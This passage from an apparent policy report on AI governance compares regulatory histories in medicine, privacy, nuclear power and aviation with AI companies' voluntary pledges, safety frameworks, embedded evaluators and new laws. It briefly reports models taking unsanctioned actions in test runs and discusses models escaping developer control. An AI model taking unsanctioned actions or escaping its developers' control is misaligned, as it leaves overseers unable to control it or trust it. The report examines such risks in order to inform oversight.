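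They also apply this reasoning to benefits. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they would look for faster ways to test drugs rather than accept the delay. Their view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes a fuller case against controlling capability. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June shutdown scores highly on all three. Nuclear non-proliferation also had these features and took decades of diplomacy, but it could focus on enriched uranium. Anyone can learn how to build AI, and rivals can match a new capability within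 months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and control access to models online. The essay argues that anyone who wants to start imposing such controls should say how far the controls would eventually go.

That is a reasonable demand, but the claim that controls gain only a few months is about the spread of capabilities that a leader has already built. It applies less to a rule that slows the leaders, particularly if their followers depend on copying them. AI also has a physical bottleneck in advanced chips, although this bottleneck is less useful once someone has published open-weight models.

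Kapoor and colleagues concede that slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, who don't need to retrain staff or wait for procurement approval. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom their essay replies, thinks AI justifies extraordinary measures because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that defences should work wherever the threat comes from. That answer holds for a cyberattack on a hospital with good backups, but it doesn't help with a disaster from which nobody can recover.

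They also question how close AI is to improving itself without people. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. These rejections matter when weighing METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled, because METR's evidence is strongest for tasks that a computer can grade.

The resilience plan's biggest weakness may be political. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* admits that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because it is easier to put burdens on AI companies than on the rest of society. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks, so exposure is growing in the systems that resilience is meant to protect.

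A government can both build better defences and slow the pace of change. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and each measure would cut the hazard by 30 percent, either alone would lower the chance to about 38 percent, and both together would lower it to about 29 percent. A slowdown also gives governments time to build the defences, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

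### What approval rules cost in medicines and apps

Medicine has the longest record of requiring companies to prove safety before they sell. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required drugmakers to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The law also required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve each new drug before it was sold. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time.

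Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of genuinely new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between market size and new drugs to predict how many companies would have introduced without the law, and concluded that the law explained the whole fall. The share of ineffective drugs hardly changed. He estimated that the net loss to patients equaled a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

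Later work attributed less of the decline in new drugs to the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where rules tightened less. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law therefore seems to have roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, on top of an increase that was happening anyway. These figures also count a breakthrough the same as a slight variation on an old drug.

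Studies of this kind are poorly suited to measuring protection against rare disasters. If an unregulated industry would cause a disaster on the scale of thalidomide once every 50 years on average, an eight-year period such as 1963 to 1970 would have an 85 percent chance of containing none. An economist studying such a period would measure all of the law's cost but little of its main benefit. The same problem would affect any early assessment of a law meant to prevent AI catastrophe.

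Regulators can sometimes approve products faster without lowering their standards. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The deadlines may still have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed its data. Much of the harm from requiring approval seems to come from waiting for overworked officials, and an AI regulator with too few experts would cause the same delays.

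Medicine also provides some evidence on capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to brand-name drugmakers designing an approval process that no generic drug could pass. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan found that when the FDA made it easier to approve generics after 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Approval costs can protect incumbents, but regulators can reduce them while still requiring drugs to pass review.

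The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had a more sudden effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of apps left the store because of the law, and that the number of new ones fell by half. They estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run, using a model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. Since nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, halving the number of new apps also prevents many that would have succeeded.

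Janssen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison because the store serves the whole world, and changes Google made at the same time could explain part of the fall. They also did not put a value on privacy. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, had better evidence on who gained. They tracked the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of them for European visitors, and concentration in that market had risen by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but not in advertising.

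The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies. A rule covering only half a dozen frontier developers would deter far fewer new companies from entering the market, unless legislators later lowered the threshold. The app study is therefore stronger evidence against broad AI rules, such as annual checks on every small business that uses AI, than against pacing.

### What Germany used instead of nuclear power

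After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a statistical model on hourly power plant data to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version of the paper, they had estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year and a higher total cost.

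The closures did remove some risk of an accident. Suppose an accident would have cost €300 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. The policy would then have been justified only if the yearly chance of an accident at the closed reactors was between 1 and 2.7 percent. The world had seen two accidents on that scale in about 15,000 reactor-years, which implies a yearly chance of roughly 0.13 percent for ten reactors. So the German reactors would have had to be about 8 to 20 times as dangerous as the historical average.

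Germany's mistake was to judge the danger of reactors without asking what people would use instead. A limit on American models could fail in the same way if it sent customers to open-weight models without safeguards. But the risk calculation for reactors relies on decades of accident records. AI has no such record, and the models that worry people most have no precedent, so nobody can show that fears of an AI catastrophe are 20 times too high or too low.

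### Inspectors from inside the industry

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, but it frightened the American nuclear industry. Within the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares all the grades with the utilities' chief executives when they meet. The grades also affect the plants' insurance premiums.

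In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had less than one. Over the same years, reactors' output rose from 56 to 88 percent of their maximum. We can't credit INPO with all of this improvement, because the government also tightened its rules. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the later sale of plants to specialist operators raised output by about 10 percent. There was no comparable group of plants without INPO, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

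Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains that the utilities cooperated because they believed another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Yet peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers ignored INPO's complaints for years. INPO could not force a change in leadership until the government regulator shut the plant down in 1987, after operators were found asleep on duty. Karpf makes the same point about banks, and it suggests that embedded evaluators at AI companies will need a regulator's backing.

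AI companies have one reason to cooperate less than the utilities did. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The American nuclear industry also almost stopped expanding, and the government licensed no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. INPO shows that companies can work together to make an existing technology safer, but it is little evidence that they can do so when the technology is advancing quickly.

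Aviation kept advancing while flying became safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, to about one in 13.7 million boardings. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment.

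The Boeing 737 MAX was the main exception. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations because of pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

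The investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX by a committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) gives reason to worry about letting AI companies certify themselves. In an internal 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying. A competent regulator was not enough when it depended on the company for its information.

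METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, so they are more independent than Boeing's inspectors were. But CNA reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants another contract may still judge its client leniently. It would be safer for a regulator to collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

### A pause that scientists ended

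In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could spread disease. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as researchers found the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

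The pause did not obviously set back medicine much. Scientists used altered bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it by 1982. It is also unclear whether the pause prevented any harm, since none of the feared outbreaks happened after the rules loosened. Its main achievement was that scientists tightened and loosened the limits as they learned more.

They had advantages that AI researchers lack. A limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and few people were getting rich. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such an agreement becomes much harder once corporate scientists dominate a field.

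### How closely these cases resemble AI

| Case | Pace of change | Who had to comply | Chance to learn from small accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines after 1962 | Years of trials for each drug | Many drugmakers | Good, from trials and patients' reports |
| German reactors after 2011 | Decades for each plant | Four utilities | Good, but the closures made no use of it |
| Apps under the GDPR | Weeks or months | Huge numbers of developers | Poor, because people seldom notice lost privacy |
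| US reactors after 1979 | Decades for each plant | About 55 utilities | Very good, because plants shared reports of minor faults |
| Airliners | A decade or more for each design | Two main manufacturers and many airlines | Very good, except when Boeing withheld information |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Months for each experiment | A limited number of laboratories | Good, with weakened bacteria in closed laboratories |
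| Frontier AI in 2026 | Months for each model | A handful of developers | Good if companies disclose incidents |

Safety improved most where small failures were common, outsiders heard about them, and somebody could punish a company that did nothing. The number of companies seems to matter less, since INPO succeeded with about 55 utilities while the FAA failed with one manufacturer. The harm from regulation itself had different causes. The GDPR put similar duties on companies of very different sizes, and Germany acted on one danger while ignoring another.

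Small accidents already happen in AI. In late July 2026, Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. But there may be no guarantee that small accidents resemble a catastrophic one. Engineers can trace the fault in a reactor that shuts down seven times a year, and the reactor is still the same machine after the repair. An AI company that fixes one model soon replaces it with another, which may fail in a new way or have faults that are harder to detect.

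The pace of inspection is the hardest feature of nuclear oversight to apply to AI. INPO's two-year inspection schedule suits reactors built to last for decades. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so an inspector on that schedule would miss most of its models.

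## Voluntary commitments: what companies promised, kept and changed

AI companies have been promising since 2023 to test and secure their systems and to restrain themselves, long enough to see whether they keep such promises. If companies hold back even when it is against their interests, governments have less to enforce. But in Gan's model a promise to go slowly does not last, because each company could gain by breaking it. Promises about speed are therefore a harder test of voluntary restraint than promises to label AI-generated images.

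### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

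Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the relevant staff handle its model weights. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

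The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The Forum publishes guidance that may help its members comply, but companies that already took safety seriously were probably more likely to join.

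Scores differed even more between promises. Companies averaged 92 percent for content provenance (marking AI-generated material so people can tell where it came from). They averaged 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17 percent for protecting model weights.

The high score for provenance is partly an artefact, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. But the eight companies that made such models still averaged 84 percent, better than the average for any other promise. An industry standard for labelling already existed, and six of the eight helped to run the coalition behind it. Labelling also does little to delay a company's next model.

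Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to catch insiders. A zero meant only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of safeguards, so these companies may still have protected their weights. Describing defences in detail may help thieves, and some of the companies hardly develop models of their own. Still, each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

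The study also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Some promises were so vague that they were hard to break. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers recommend that future promises be precise, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and include a way for the public to check them.

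### What the companies' safety frameworks commit them to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies stating which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies did so. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one when the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks in 2025.

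In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent.

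These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop it. It may be fairer to compare each company with what its competitors have already agreed to. A company that copied the strongest provision on each criterion from whichever competitor had it would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where companies could borrow well-tested practices from banks, such as internal audits and a senior risk officer who is not responsible for sales. Companies have less excuse for lacking these practices than for lacking precautions against losing control of a model, where the median score was 6 percent but more of the methods have yet to be invented.

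A company can also behave worse than its framework suggests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised. Grok 4's scores on cybersecurity tests exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4, had no such thresholds. In it, xAI also wrote that it "may" do several things it had committed to in an earlier version. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies sometimes have good reasons for such changes, but that outsiders can't judge them if the company doesn't explain why it made them.

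Google DeepMind also made its framework less precise. One threshold had been an AI system that substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version dropped the example and the dates. It also replaced the names of the three councils that reviewed risks with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible.

Anthropic has been more open about its failures. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The breach was trivial and the explanation sensible, but the company still changed a rule it had just broken.

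The most recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering conduct as well as policies. No company got better than a C+ overall. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, was a D+.

| Company | Score for the 2023 promises (Wang and colleagues) | Score for its framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
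|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which got the lowest score, objected that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards. The grades therefore deserve some caution, but readers can use the companies' own documents to check the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a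 danger threshold.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. The original approach "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the company could make them safe, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. An executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

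Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place, but it reclassified some future ones, such as security strong enough to stop very well-resourced thieves, as recommendations for the industry.

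Gan's model only partly supports this argument. If one of three labs cuts its research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, so restraint by one company still makes people safer. However, Gan assumes that all three labs are equally dangerous and that nobody loses anything else when one falls behind. Anthropic's argument depends on the company being safer than its rivals and on its research making them safer too. Both may be true, but every company in the race has an incentive to believe the same about itself.

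The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Stelling and colleagues point out that the version in force in 2025 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The person who led the rewrite concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself to pause. That person had been pushing for the change for about a year, so for much of 2025 outsiders were relying on a promise that someone influential inside the company wanted to remove.

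In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. It was hard to see why any other company would make such a promise if the one best known for caution couldn't keep it.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only to what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that can replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely.

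- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

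Neither promise applies in the situation between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, which also looks most like the industry in late 2026. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled puts the company near its own threshold, and several rivals are not far behind. If the best grade for existential safety is a D+, it would be hard to find strong evidence that all of them have catastrophic risk under control.

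Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In July, it clarified that AI meets the threshold only if it makes overall progress dramatically faster, not if it just keeps progress from slowing down. That is a reasonable way to define runaway improvement, which Anthropic admits it has struggled to define. But being able to redefine the trigger for its own promise gives the company a lot of freedom.

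In April, the company also stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and in November it did pause. It therefore still showed restraint after dropping its promise, but competitors no longer had a commitment they could rely on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm stops more readily if it expects its rival to stop too, and a company that says only that it might pause does little to create that expectation.

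### Safeguards that depend on what a rival does

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that real-world risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked this clause and other changes at the time. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

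There is a decent argument for these clauses when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the least protected model available. Once a weakly protected model exists, strict filters on a similarly capable one may inconvenience honest customers more than attackers.

The argument doesn't work for models that might escape their developers' control, because each company's models add to the total risk. Suppose each of three companies has a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of a model every month, for a total of about 0.3 percent. If one becomes careless and its risk triples, the total rises to 0.5 percent. If the other two then relax their precautions until their risks are 0.25 percent each, the total rises to 0.8 percent. Relaxing that far would meet OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the rival, but its condition about overall risk should rule it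 out.

OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule that group. OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, but says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

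### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of protection:

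1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking other people's systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
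4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This is better designed than the promises of 2023. It covers fewer companies, most of which build frontier models, and calls for specific institutions instead of good intentions. Companies would also have to make real changes to meet it. When SaferAI graded the six companies' frameworks, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit, and OpenAI was the only one with a clearly described board committee for risk.

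However, the Accord repeats the biggest mistake of 2023 by not requiring companies to publish their audit results. It sets no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord also lets each company choose its own speed, which may be why Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a joint plan, could sign the same document as Amodei. Gan finds that the Accord does not slow the race in the model, because a lab still gains just as much by getting ahead. Better audits could even make labs go faster. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old speed. But labs would have less reason to wait once the danger was lower, so they would speed up and the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

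The Accord would still make people safer in this example, since the labs cancel only about a quarter of the improvement. The model doesn't measure how well auditors and board committees work, so the benefit could be larger or smaller. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. That would make the audits compulsory, but companies would still be racing.

### Delays that companies chose for themselves

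A company's promise to hold back is easier to believe if it has already sacrificed something to do so. OpenAI held back when it interrupted training of GPT-6 Astra for two weeks, but it probably sacrificed little. A company that stops a training run can use the chips to serve customers or try smaller experiments, and by Gan's formula a delay that short barely affects its chance of leading the industry. The interruption also happened before OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside the company, so outsiders had little chance to check what stopped and for how long.

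Anthropic announced three restraints on 30 November 2026. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

If the training delay put Anthropic six weeks behind two equally advanced rivals, its chance of winning commercial leadership in Gan's model would fall from 33 to about 31 percent. That lower chance, together with income arriving later, would cost the company about 4 percent of everything it expects to own. But if the delay sets back its capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, its chance of winning would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point.

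The effect of the release hold depends on what Anthropic has ready. It had released Fable 5.2 earlier in November, so customers still had a recent model, and the hold costs it no revenue until it finishes a better one. If the reports that Anthropic already has far more capable models are right, it is giving up revenue now. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the hold is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Customers can tell whether the company keeps this promise because they will notice a new model, but they can't see which models its own staff are using.

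The 14-day rule is harder to check, because an outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to know whether its researchers had used a new model early. But "14 days" has a clear meaning, unlike most of the language in the safety frameworks, so someone with access to those records could tell whether Anthropic had kept its word.

There is also no outside test for when the training delay should end, so the decision is left to the company that wants to train the model. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). Publishing it is a goal in one of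 Anthropic's safety roadmaps, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, at a time when the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The jump doesn't reveal why Anthropic acted. Anyone who suspects that it chose the moment with investors in mind can reasonably point out that a company selling shares can benefit from looking careful and from hinting that its next model is powerful enough to need care. A delay that also pleases investors can still be good for safety. The jump is better evidence about cost, since shareholders apparently did not expect to lose much. This fits the estimate that the delay would hardly slow the company down.

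A longer delay would be a better test. Amodei still considers stopping AI development undesirable and infeasible, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a promise nobody can check in advance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve part of this problem. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

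OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The right to publish is a real change, since SaferAI found in 2025 that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But the limits on what evaluators study could matter more than the redactions. An evaluator who agrees to study one kind of risk may never see another, and readers of the report will not know what was missed. Publication delays also do more harm in AI than in most industries, because a company may have replaced the model by the time people read about its faults.

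METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic shows the value and limits of access. No outsider could have produced it from public information, and its conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. The evaluators changed their minds as they worked, which suggests that they took the evidence seriously, but also that they could have reached a different conclusion if they had stopped earlier or if the company had shown them less.

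Anthropic's scaling policy partly addresses the problem of redactions. The company publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and aims to have outsiders review them. These reviewers see the redacted material and must say in a published report whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. They may not reveal confidential information, but are otherwise free to criticise the company. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick friendly ones. If every embedded evaluator had to comment on redactions in this way, readers would at least know how much they were missing.

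Employees can provide another check, because they know more than outsiders. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 it narrowed its commitment to share unredacted risk reports internally, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. The company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, so the change may well have made theft less likely, but it also left fewer people able to notice if a report was misleading.

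Embedded evaluators from METR could make Anthropic's latest promises much easier to check. They should be able to find out whether the company starts training before January and whether its researchers wait 14 days before using a new model. If Anthropic decided to stop waiting, the evaluators could tell the public but could not stop the training run.

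## What laws, regulators' orders and lawsuits have changed

Unlike an evaluator, a court or regulator can order an AI company to stop. Governments began using that power on AI developers in 2023. It is often hard to tell whether an order worked, because these companies constantly change their products and policies anyway.

A measure probably changed what a developer did if the developer acted after officials adopted or threatened it, would not have acted otherwise, and stuck to the change. The second condition is the hardest to establish. It helps to know whether the developer had ignored the same request before, and whether companies the measure didn't cover did the same thing. Timing alone is weak evidence. For example, Anthropic announced its training delay 18 days after a group of nonprofits sued to stop it and four other companies from developing stronger models, but Amodei had been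 arguing for a slowdown since September.

### What the three main laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

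New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year after California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Polk. Unlike California's law, it creates an office to administer its rules, within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers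 one way to show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Models with the strictest duties | Trained with over 10^26 operations, by companies with revenue over $500 million | The same | Generally those trained with over 10^25 operations |
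| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(The New York penalties are those that Hochul's office announced when she signed the bill.)

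A company with yearly revenue of $30 billion takes in enough to pay California's maximum penalty in about 18 minutes and the largest European fine in 11 days. The AI Office can also test a model itself and restrict its sale in Europe, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These laws give California and New York no such power, and even their penalties face a federal threat. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

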